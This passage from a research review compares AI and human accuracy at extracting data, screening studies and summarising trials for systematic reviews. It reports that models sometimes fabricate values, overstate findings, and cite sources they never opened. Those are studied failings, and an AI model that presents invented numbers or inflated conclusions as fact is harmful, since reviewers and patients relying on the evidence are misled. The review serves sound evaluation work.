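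The developers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analysis in each of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 search results. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

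This is good evidence that AI can find eligible trials that a published Cochrane review does not include, but much weaker evidence about how well AI extracts data. Two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified otto-SR's output for the meta-analyses, so the pooled results don't show what the system would have produced alone. The changes in significance also don't show that three of the 12 reviews were wrong, because an update can add trials published after the original search, and a few extra trials can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04.

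The developers have toned down their claims. In the original abstract of June 2025, which rvallee reposted on an online forum, they wrote that LLMs could conduct reviews autonomously with "superhuman performance", and that otto-SR had done about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. The revised abstract omits both statements and mentions the human verification.

Detailed critiques of the study are hard to find, perhaps because outsiders have had little chance to try the system. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released it publicly as of 2026. The librarian who wrote the page had spoken to them but said in July 2025 that she could not assess the system without access. More broadly, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that such studies rarely include safeguards that others can verify.

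### Less favourable results

Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026) repeated a review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer using Nested Knowledge, an online review platform. Cochrane ranked the platform in the top two for its CESAR trial, according to slides published by the National Academies.

The platform's LLM-based feature extracted an average of 72.9% of data items correctly, ranging from 57.7% to 88.5% across articles. Overall, 13.4% of items were wrong, 5.3% were incomplete and 7.9% were missing. Counting incomplete answers as correct would raise the average to 78%.

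That is far below the 91.0% in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, but the two figures measure different things. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues scored the AI's answers before anyone had corrected them. They also used the traditional review as the benchmark, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements, so they have no human error rate for the same task. But a 27% shortfall is too large to explain mainly by errors in the benchmark, unless the original review was unusually careless.

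An open-source system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had similar trouble with trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. It got 72.6% of items right when scored against human extraction. With o3, a later OpenAI model, it got 75.3% on five more recent trials. Its developers judged it useful for extracting text alongside a person, but not yet accurate enough for numbers, which a meta-analysis needs most.

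Some AI tools are usually right about the data they extract but miss a lot of it. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. All three models had high precision but poor recall, so a blank cell could mean that the model had missed a value the trial reported.

How well Elicit does depends on what counts as a good answer. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's entries for 20 trials with summaries on a nursing website, using seven items per trial, or 140 in all. One trained reviewer had written each summary and another had checked it.

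| Elicit's entry, compared with the human one | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Correct, with more information | 29.3% |
| Equal | 20.7% |
| Partly equal, with important information missing | 45.7% |
| Different or wrong | 4.3% |

Elicit was therefore right 50% of the time if an answer has to be complete, or 96% if it only has to avoid contradicting the human one. Bianchi and colleagues added the top category during peer review. Before that, they had no separate way to credit Elicit for correct information that the human reviewers had left out. They also note that extra information isn't always useful, and that a shorter entry may reflect a different view of what matters.

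In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) found 19 studies up to January 2025 that compared AI with people on review tasks. In the five that tested data extraction, using Claude 2 and versions of GPT-4, the AI got between 4% and 31% of items wrong, with a median of 14%. The tools did worse at assessing the risk of bias (median 27% wrong) and worst at finding studies, where they missed a median of 91%. Clark and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools without human oversight, but that they could help people with most tasks other than searching.

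The AI's median error rate of 14% is not far from the human rates of around 11%, and its true rate may be lower, because all five studies used human extraction as the reference standard. However, Clark and colleagues rated most of the 19 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias. Some researchers already knew the answers to the tasks they set, or adjusted their instructions during the evaluation to improve the AI's score.

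### Tests of newer models

Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 the full text of 536 papers that simulated the spread of COVID-19. The models filled in the same 21 fields that people had filled in for the original review. GPT-4.1 matched the human answers 78.0% of the time and GPT-5.0 81.7%, with partial credit for incomplete answers. People had taken about a year to extract the data, while each model's run cost under $10.

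In the original review, two people independently extracted data from each paper, and a third chose the final answer when they disagreed. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 74% of the answers, and GPT-5.0 matched the final answer on 81.7%. These figures can't be compared directly because only the second measures agreement with the final answer. If the third person always picked one of the two reviewers' answers, the average reviewer matched the final answer on 87% (the 74% plus half of the remaining 26%), which is higher than the model's score. But this comparison favors the reviewers, since their own answers were used to determine the final ones, so the study doesn't show which was more accurate.

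*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used an approach similar to the alternative annotator test. Three experts read each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer and answered a long questionnaire about it. The researchers then added each model's answers to the experts' and checked whether agreement fell. Agreement did not change significantly with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were too lenient, often accepting that a paper met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer when the experts did not.

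This is encouraging, but 24 papers are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The comparison with experts also mostly covers questions of judgement. A single trainee answered the questions that involved finding and copying facts, so there was no agreement between experts to compare the models with on ordinary data extraction.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, November 2026) tested six current tools, including the AI agents Codex and Claude Code. Three of the tools received all 102 articles used in a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume, and had to identify the ones that discussed it substantially. All three found all 18 of these articles, but they also selected between 40% and 79% of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing. As a result, only 21% to 35% of the articles they selected were correct (their positive predictive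 value). The models in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* had the opposite problem. "Substantial" discussion is also harder to define than a sample size, and people would probably disagree about some of the same articles.

The best recent figures come from Elicit, a company that sells an AI tool. In May 2026, it reported 96% accuracy for data extraction in an evaluation covering 994 Cochrane reviews. It also cites a customer's check against expert extraction, in which 1,502 of Elicit's entries were correct and nine were wrong. That 0.6% error rate is lower than any of the human rates for data extraction discussed so far. It may well be accurate for that review, but companies can choose which customers' results to publish.

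Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (3 December 2026) reported on a paper by academics at Oxford and Imperial College London, who say that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster but that people will still need to oversee them.

### Why the results differ so much

| Source | AI | Scored against | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
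| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, plus a human checker | Human extraction with adjudication | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| otto-SR study | o3-mini | Original reviews after adjudication | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Clark and colleagues (five studies) | Claude 2, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Human extraction | 69–96% | Not measured |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | Nested Knowledge | Traditional review | 72.9% | Not measured |
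| Insomnia trials | GPT-4o; o3 | Human extraction | 72.6%; 75.3% | Not measured |
| Cinar and colleagues | GPT-4.1; GPT-5.0 | Human consensus | 78.0%; 81.7% | Not measured |

Only the first two rows show how accurate people were on the same items. AI did best in those rows, partly because both studies used adjudication. In the other rows, even a perfect AI would score about 89% if the human data were only as accurate as the human-only group's in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial.

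Accuracy also depends heavily on the papers and the items being extracted. Two of the five extraction studies that Clark and colleagues found used the same ten trials of psoriasis drugs, on which Claude 2 got about 96% right. The GPT-4o system that got 72.6% on the insomnia trials later got 96.3% on those ten. An accuracy of 96% is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the tool had to extract.

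Accuracy also varies between items in the same papers. In the pancreatic cancer review, Nested Knowledge got 84% of items right for patients' use of healthcare, such as hospital stays, but only 66% for costs and 63% for basic study characteristics. A quarter of the cost items were wrong. In Cinar and colleagues' test, accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% across fields and tended to be lowest for complex or subjective ones. Elicit gave more information than the human reviewers about study design for all 20 trials, but for 19 of them it left out important information about the treatment's effects.

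Some extraction errors occur because the data never reach the model. When Bianchi and colleagues tested Elicit in 2024, it could not read figures, and five of the 20 trials presented data in charts, graphs or tables. The company has since added a feature for extracting data from tables. Cinar and colleagues warn that the software that converts a PDF for the model may lose tables, footnotes, appendices or text in several columns. Better conversion software might fix these errors, but a better model would not.

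Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. On the ten psoriasis trials, the GPT-4o system got 84.4% right when it had to extract every item at once. Its developers then had it extract four items at a time and ask again about any item for which it had found nothing. Accuracy rose to 96.3%, with about a quarter as many errors. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, instructions written for each medical topic helped the models find up to 15% more of the relevant data. *EviStreams* (2026), which tested extraction on four sets of clinical papers, found that changing the model or the software around it changed the F1 score by only a few points, and did not always raise it. How clearly people had defined each item mattered far more. Human extractors also need clear definitions. In Tendal and colleagues' experiment, vague protocols led methodologists to different numbers.

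Almost every published trial tested models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the results probably understate what AI can do now, though it is hard to say by how much. In Cinar and colleagues' test, GPT-5.0 scored less than four points higher than GPT-4.1, but errors in the human data may have hidden some of the improvement.

A closer successor to the Gartlehner trial is under way. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* describes a plan to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human checker with one person extracting and another verifying, using 100 trials in children. The researchers will also test whether the model can find and correct its own errors, and whether it gives the same answers a week and a month later. They chose Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, for its balance of cost, speed and reasoning. Anthropic has since released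 stronger models.

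## Do AI errors differ in kind from human errors?

AI errors differ from human errors mostly in degree. People and AI both leave out more data than they get wrong, and both have the most trouble when a trial report contains several plausible numbers. AI seems more likely than people to attach a correct number to the wrong group or analysis, and many models overstate findings more than expert writers do. Two differences are closer to differences in kind. AI sometimes outputs a value that has no source, and a single model can repeat the same mistake in every review that uses it.

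### Omission and fabrication

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, gave 30 articles from three reviews to Elicit and ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Each tool extracted the study design, participant characteristics and the review's main outcome, for 180 answers in total. Twenty-four answers were wrong or incomplete, and in 17 of those (71%) the tool had only left something out. In Rice and colleagues' audit of human extraction, missed data made up 75% of the errors. The two studies counted errors differently, but most errors in both were omissions.

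The other seven answers contained incorrect data. Helms Andersen and colleagues call these "confabulations", though not all were fabricated. One was a real number from the article with the wrong label, and another was a correct calculation using the wrong figures. The other five, about 3% of all the answers, each included a value that was not in the article.

People also enter numbers that nobody can trace, as they did for about 5% of the trials in Xu and colleagues' audit. But those numbers probably had a source, such as an email from an investigator or a calculation on scrap paper, that the reviewer might be able to explain, whereas a value fabricated by a model has none. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) makes a similar distinction for summaries: people who add outside material more often do so deliberately, to give context, while models more often fabricate it.

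Newer models may fabricate less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* checked 75 free-text answers from each of four models and found nothing invented or distorted in those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had two such errors and GPT-5 Nano had seven, all of them misreadings of technical details. The larger models did worse when asked to look for faults. When asked whether the papers contradicted themselves, GPT-5 reported two contradictions that did not exist and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that some subgroup figures did not add up, although the figures in its own answer did.

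Language models sometimes invent references. Human authors often misquote their sources, but they rarely make up a paper. The risk of an invented reference is small in data extraction, where the reviewer supplies the article, and larger when a model searches for studies or drafts the text of a review.

### Which items go wrong

*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI at turning each of 49 free-text ultrasound reports into a table of 185 fields. The reports came from a Canadian clinic that treats endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The best of the three models, gpt-oss:20b, is small enough to run on a personal computer, so patients' data stayed on site.

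| Type of field | Number of fields | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Number | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Category | 157 | 77.3% |

The model did well on dates and numbers but worse where it had to interpret a negative finding or match a doctor's wording to a fixed list of terms. The figures behind this comparison are approximate, because together they imply overall accuracy of about 78%, while the paper reports 86%.

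A human research assistant doing the same job was right 98.4% of the time. That is about three wrong fields per report, compared with 26 for the model if its 86% accuracy is taken at face value. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine, and most of the assistant's mistakes broke data-entry rules. For example, the assistant read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but did not split them across three fields.

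Li, Deslandes and colleagues call the two patterns complementary and suggest that people concentrate on the fields that need interpretation. Their data do not fully support this. They do not give the assistant's accuracy for each type of field, and the model's remaining errors with numbers included the same failure to split measurements. The assistant made only three errors per report, and so must also have been far more accurate than the model on categories.

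Numbers are often the hardest items to extract from trial reports. Of the 24 errors that Helms Andersen's team found, 17 were in the review's main outcome and only one was in the study design. People struggle with the same items, and their error rates are higher for scores on scales than for simple counts. The difficulty seems to depend more on how many plausible candidates the text contains than on whether the item is a number or a word. An ultrasound report usually gives one size for each nodule, while the anxiety trial's article gives eight means for the drug group.

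The error pattern also depends partly on the software. Ten of the errors in that study occurred only with ChatGPT, and seven of those involved running text. Six occurred only with Elicit, and four of those involved tables. These counts are tiny, but they give some reason to doubt that AI errors follow one typical pattern.

The ultrasound model's accuracy also varied more from one report to the next, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, compared with two for the assistant. The model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports with unusual formatting or many negative findings. Human extraction errors cluster in certain papers too, so this is another difference of degree.

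### The right number in the wrong place

For a meta-analysis, an extractor has to link each number to the right group, outcome, time point and analysis, which computer scientists call binding. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model, do this on 52 papers from five fields, including medicine and civil engineering. Scores fell as the tasks got harder. Extracting only the sample size gave an F1 score of 0.70, pairing each predictor with the outcome it was supposed to explain gave 0.26, and adding the statistical method to each pair gave 0.21.

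In 15.5% of the wrong answers about pairs, the models identified the right two variables but swapped the predictor and the outcome. In 21.6% of the wrong answers on the fuller records, they identified a correct pair but attached it to a method, result or condition from elsewhere in the same paper. They also missed a larger share of the results in papers that had many, finding 45% in papers with one to five results and 32% in papers with more than 30.

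The kinds of error the paper reports are more trustworthy than its scores. One person made the reference standard, and nobody checked it. The paper reports an F1 of 0.00 for complete records, which is inconsistent with models finding 32% to 45% of them. It also gives the combined length of each field's nine to eleven articles as about 20,000 tokens, which is much too short for that many full papers, so either the figure is a misprint or the models did not receive all the text.

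A more recent model made similar mistakes. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the results of a lung cancer trial in one pass, for all patients and for subgroups defined by a protein on the tumour. Only 55.6% of the cells on overall survival were correct, and two rows were missing. In one subgroup the model swapped the median survival times of the two treatment groups, 10.2 and 8.4 months, which reverses the apparent effect. The team, some of whom work for the company HopeAI, chose this single trial to illustrate the problem.

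Their own system works in stages. Several copies of a model first agree on the names of the treatments, subgroups and outcomes, then fill in the table, reread the article and correct the entries. In a test on 30 cancer trials, the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval matched the article for 690 of 804 results (86%). The system did as well on subgroups as on whole trials. Some binding errors therefore come from asking a model to do everything at once, and a better workflow can remove them.

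People also misplace numbers. Swapped groups made up about 2% of the errors in Xu and colleagues' audit, and correct values in the wrong place made up about 4% of those in Rice and colleagues'. The shares in Tan and D'Souza's test are several times higher. But the human figures leave out many errors that look like binding failures, such as recording people who stopped a treatment as cases of heart failure. The true gap is therefore probably smaller.

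### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They tested the older models from January 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who it applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one trial found that patients given aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than those given enoxaparin. A model's summary said in general terms that enoxaparin is more effective.

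The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion. The last column shows the results when the model was instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
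| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy worsened the results of every model tested except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

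The human comparison used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion that the experts' summaries did (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the result because an odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the experts' rate.

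The method also measures wording, and some present-tense conclusions are justified. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might do worse. Trial investigators can too. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts when the trial failed to confirm its hypothesis. The comparison between AI and people therefore depends on which people are chosen. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rate sweeping scientific statements more highly than either the public or experts do, which may be one reason models overstate results.

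The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven tools that search for sources and write a report with citations. An LLM compared each main conclusion with the evidence in the cited documents. For every tool on every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence. The share was 23% to 32% for two versions of GPT-5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some of these rates may be too high, since a human rater agreed with the LLM on only 62% of the conclusions it flagged. Claude was the most cautious family in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but did worse than GPT-5.6 in this one, so a model family's reputation is a poor guide to how often it will overstate evidence.

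The tools overstate conclusions partly because they hardly read their sources. On one set of questions, the smaller GPT-5.6 model opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full texts and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for the GPT model and from 61% to 25% for Claude. Providing only the texts or only the instructions reduced overstatement much less.

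Models can also recognise many of their own overstatements. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had studied 40 questions taken from new papers. In 43 cases a model described an older paper as answering the question completely or almost completely, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. Neither study included reports written by people, so they don't show whether current models overstate more than human reviewers.

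### Taking spin at face value

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Boutron's clinician experiment on 22 models from 2024 or earlier. It used the same questions and the same 30 abstracts of cancer trials, each in versions with and without spin. Spin raised ratings of a treatment's benefit by an average of 3.38 points out of 10 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Every model was more susceptible than the clinicians.

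Part of that gap may be legitimate, because the rewritten abstracts do more than tone down the language. One adds the death rates in both groups and a secondary outcome that showed no difference, which should lead a careful reader to rate the treatment lower. But the clinicians had the same two versions, so these changes don't explain why the models reacted more strongly.

Many models could detect the spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, while the models averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even models that detected spin well were swayed by it when they rated the treatment. Asking a model to look for spin and then rate the benefit, in the same prompt, cut the average effect of spin from 3.38 points to 1.14. That is within the clinicians' confidence interval, so with this prompt, spin swayed the models about as much as it swayed clinicians.

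The models also carried spin into plain-language summaries. Yun and colleagues had them rewrite the abstracts in plain language, and three models then rated the summaries. Treatments scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No people rated these summaries, and the model raters were themselves susceptible to spin, so the effect on a human reader could be much smaller.

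### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Their largest dataset has 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim's team knew of no public link between them.

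Some of this would happen with people too, because question writers design wrong answers to be tempting, but Kim and colleagues had no human comparison group. A trial report also contains many more numbers that could be extracted by mistake than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers, so the rates won't carry over to data extraction.

There is little direct evidence on extraction. In Helms Andersen's study, Elicit made errors on 10 of 90 items and ChatGPT on 14. Both were wrong on four items, compared with about 1.6 expected if their errors were independent. An overlap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in 20, and it could mean that those four items were hard. The two tools made the same error on only one of the four.

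*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* has the clearest comparison with people. The four models' answers were more alike than the three experts'. When asked about a paper's weaknesses, the experts tended to pick different ones, while the models tended to give the same list and leave out the same things, such as whether the sample was large enough. However, the models' invented and distorted details did not overlap.

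People share errors too, through common training and ambiguous papers, as when all five students in Tendal and colleagues' experiment excluded the same trial.

### What shared errors do to a pooled result

Besides whether two extractors make the same mistake on one item, it matters for a meta-analysis whether one extractor's errors in different trials go in the same direction. Suppose a review pools 20 equally weighted trials, and the extracted effect in each is typically wrong by 0.1. If the errors are independent, some effects will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error in the pooled result is then 0.1 ÷ √20, or about 0.022. If every effect is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the pooled result is also wrong by 0.1.

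Most real cases fall in between. If each of *k* trials has an error with standard deviation σ and mean zero, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ (rho), then

typical pooled error = σ × √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ *k*)

The formula comes from adding the errors' *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *k*² to get the variance of the average. The table uses σ = 0.1.

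| Correlation between errors | 20 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the pooled error with 20 trials and more than triples it with 100. Adding trials eventually stops helping, because the pooled error cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 0.032 at this correlation.

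The correlation between human errors may be close to the one in the top row, since Xu and colleagues' corrections raised about as many estimates as they lowered. It could be higher within one review, because an extractor who confuses standard errors with standard deviations will probably do it repeatedly.

Nobody seems to have published the same count for AI extraction. Models do show bias in one direction on questions of judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated papers more favourably than the experts did, and most models in the summary studies erred towards stronger claims. We don't know whether their errors in copying numbers are also biased. There is no obvious reason for miscopied digits to favour the drug, but a preference for the most prominent result in an article would favour it, because authors tend to give their best results the most space.

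### Repeat runs, new prompts and new versions

A model can give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose words partly at random. In the test of GPT-5 on cancer papers, the model answered 16 questions 30 times each, and 92.3% of its answers matched its most common answer to the question. It gave the same answer every time to 11 of the questions, and departed from its most common answer about a quarter of the time on the other five. A second run would therefore reveal some doubtful items, but only those where the model's answers vary.

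An error can also be stable across repeated runs. Ren and colleagues had a single DeepSeek model screen over 2,200 cancer trials 30 times. Its accuracy barely changed from run to run, which would have made it look reliable, but on average it found only 58% of the eligible trials.

The wording of a prompt can affect an AI's output more than random variation does. Telling DeepSeek to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the share of its summaries with broad conclusions, from 46% to 87%. But a prompt that named the seven most important fields in the ultrasound reports raised accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%. Reviewers can't tell whether a small change of wording will have a large effect or almost none without testing it.

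New versions of a model can be worse than old ones. With the same simple prompt and the same 100 medical abstracts, the share of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 51% for LLaMA 2 to 89% for LLaMA 3.3. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 50% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41% for ChatGPT-4.5. An online tool may also switch models halfway through a long review and treat the first and last trials differently. Human teams have a similar problem when a member leaves, but they usually notice the change.

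Unlike AI, people get tired. Li, Deslandes and colleagues observed staff extracting data from ultrasound reports and identified fatigue from constant checking as a source of unnoticed copying mistakes. Evidence on how much people's accuracy falls over a day, or how their interpretation of a form drifts over months, is hard to find.

Models can do worse when they have more to read, which is their closest equivalent to human fatigue. GPT-5 found only one of 13 contradictions that a person had identified when it was given whole papers, but 12 when it was given only the relevant passages. Tan and D'Souza's models also did worse with all of a field's papers at once than with one at a time. A reviewer can fix this by splitting up the task, which is easier than relieving a colleague's fatigue.

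### Why equal error rates need not mean equal harm

Suppose a person and a model each extract 20 equally weighted trials of the anxiety drug, and each gets four effects wrong by 0.5 on the standardised scale, an error rate of 20%. If each of the person's errors is equally likely to favour the drug or the placebo, there is a 7 in 8 chance that the pooled result moves by 0.05 or less. If all four of the model's errors favour the drug, the pooled result moves by 0.1. A true effect of 0.05 would then appear as 0.15, three times its actual size.

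The type of error also matters. An omitted value usually removes a trial from the analysis, which makes the result less precise but biases it only if the missing trials differ from the rest. A fabricated or misplaced value stays in the analysis and can bias the result in either direction. Fabricated values are often easier to catch than misplaced ones, because a search of the article won't find a fabricated number but will find one taken from the wrong group. This check doesn't work for values the extractor had to calculate, because correct ones may not appear in the article either.

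The largest difference is how far a mistake spreads. If 50 teams each write a review, and each independently has a 10% chance of misreading a common way of reporting results, about five reviews will be wrong, and other reviews of the same treatments may expose them. If all 50 teams rely on one model with a 10% chance of the same misreading, the expected number of faulty reviews is still five, but there is a 90% chance that none are wrong and a 10% chance that all 50 are. If all 50 are wrong, their agreement will appear to confirm the wrong answer. Shared mistakes can be easier to correct, however, because once somebody finds one, the teams know what to look for and can rerun the extraction in hours.

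## How accurate must AI be before reviewers rely on it?

Review organisations have no agreed threshold. Some researchers would accept an AI that errs about as often as one person. Agencies that assess treatments for health systems tend to ask for the performance of two people working together. Many reviewers say they will accept AI as long as none of its errors changes a review's conclusions. Cochrane has set numerical limits for CESAR, its AI trial. Both the AI-assisted group and the group working without AI in Gartlehner and colleagues' 2025 extraction trial would have failed to meet those limits.

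### As good as one person

The main evidence for a human-level standard comes from screening. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 reviews that one US centre carried out between 2010 and 2017. Two people independently judged each of 139,467 abstracts, and a record went on to full-text reading if either of them selected it. The team counted a decision as an error if it conflicted with the final list of included studies. By that definition, 10.76% of the 278,934 abstract decisions were errors, ranging from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care. The paper's total of 329,332 decisions also includes 50,398 full-text decisions, which the error rate excludes.

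Wang and colleagues argue that people tend to expect a zero error rate from AI before using it, although the human screeners who serve as its gold standard get about one abstract in nine wrong. They conclude that "achieving error rates similar to humans may be adequate", and that such a tool could replace one of the two screeners. Some of them work for Evidence Partners, which sells the screening software the reviewers used and would benefit from a lower accuracy standard for AI. But the software logged the decisions automatically, so this conflict of interest is more a reason to question the argument than the error figures.

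The 10.76% error rate is a poor target because it combines two very different mistakes. Wrongly including an abstract takes each screener about seven minutes of full-text reading, while wrongly excluding one can permanently remove an eligible study from the review. The paper doesn't report the two separately, but its other figures limit how common wrong exclusions can be. Only 5.48% of records ended up in the reviews, and at most one of the two screeners can have rejected each of these, because a record that both rejected went no further. Wrong exclusions therefore made up at most about 2.7% of decisions, or a quarter of all errors. The rest were inclusions that full-text reading later overturned. Many of these were hardly mistakes, because an abstract may not contain the information a screener needs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

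A tool that rejected every abstract would have an error rate of 5.48%, half the human rate, and would find no studies at all.

Sensitivity is a better basis for comparison. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, cite a randomised trial in which people screening alone missed 13% of relevant studies. A tool would therefore need a sensitivity of 87% to match one person.

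"Human-level" is even vaguer for data extraction. Tahmasebi and colleagues, who are running CESAR, write that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors, most of them minor. Rice and colleagues found about 11% before correction. A developer who only has to match "human error" can choose the figure that favors their product.

### As good as two people

If two screeners each miss 13% of relevant studies and their misses are independent, both will miss the same study 1.7% of the time (0.13 × 0.13). Replacing the pair with a tool as good as one screener would therefore increase misses from about one relevant study in 60 to one in eight. Real pairs do worse than this, because a badly written abstract can mislead both screeners, but the gap is still large. It is the best argument for the stricter standard that a tool should match the process it replaces.

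In *Performance Metrics for AI in SLRs*, Martin, Simon and Fox searched screening guidance published between 2023 and 2025 for accuracy thresholds. Their sources included NICE in England, IQWiG in Germany and Canada's Drug Agency, which assess treatments for health systems. None of these bodies sets a number. Martin and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that AI must have very high sensitivity, miss no important evidence and be non-inferior to two people, meaning worse by at most a small margin. Taken literally, these demands conflict, because two people sometimes miss important evidence too.

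IQWiG comes closest to giving a numerical threshold. Its 2023 methods guidance allows validated classifiers to support study selection and cites one from Cochrane with 99% sensitivity. That tool recognises types of study, which is easier than judging whether a trial fits a particular protocol. The Canadian agency says only that reviewers must weigh any time saved against the risk of missing evidence. Martin and colleagues' work is a conference abstract, and they used an AI web crawler to review the guidance, so "consensus" may be too strong a word. The abstract also doesn't cover data extraction.

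Their own advice is to let AI exclude clearly irrelevant records and have people verify everything it keeps. This saves time, but the more serious error, wrongly excluding a study, goes unchecked because nobody reads the excluded records. The advice works only if the tool has a very high threshold for excluding a record.

When AI works alongside a person, the pair must match the accuracy of two people, but the AI can be less accurate than a person. Suppose a person misses 13% of relevant studies and the AI misses 20%. If their misses are independent and a record stays in when either selects it, together they miss 2.6%. Flemyng and colleagues suggest this arrangement for rapid reviews, where one person often screens abstracts alone. Even a mediocre tool helps there, as long as it can only add records to the person's selection.

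### No error that changes a conclusion

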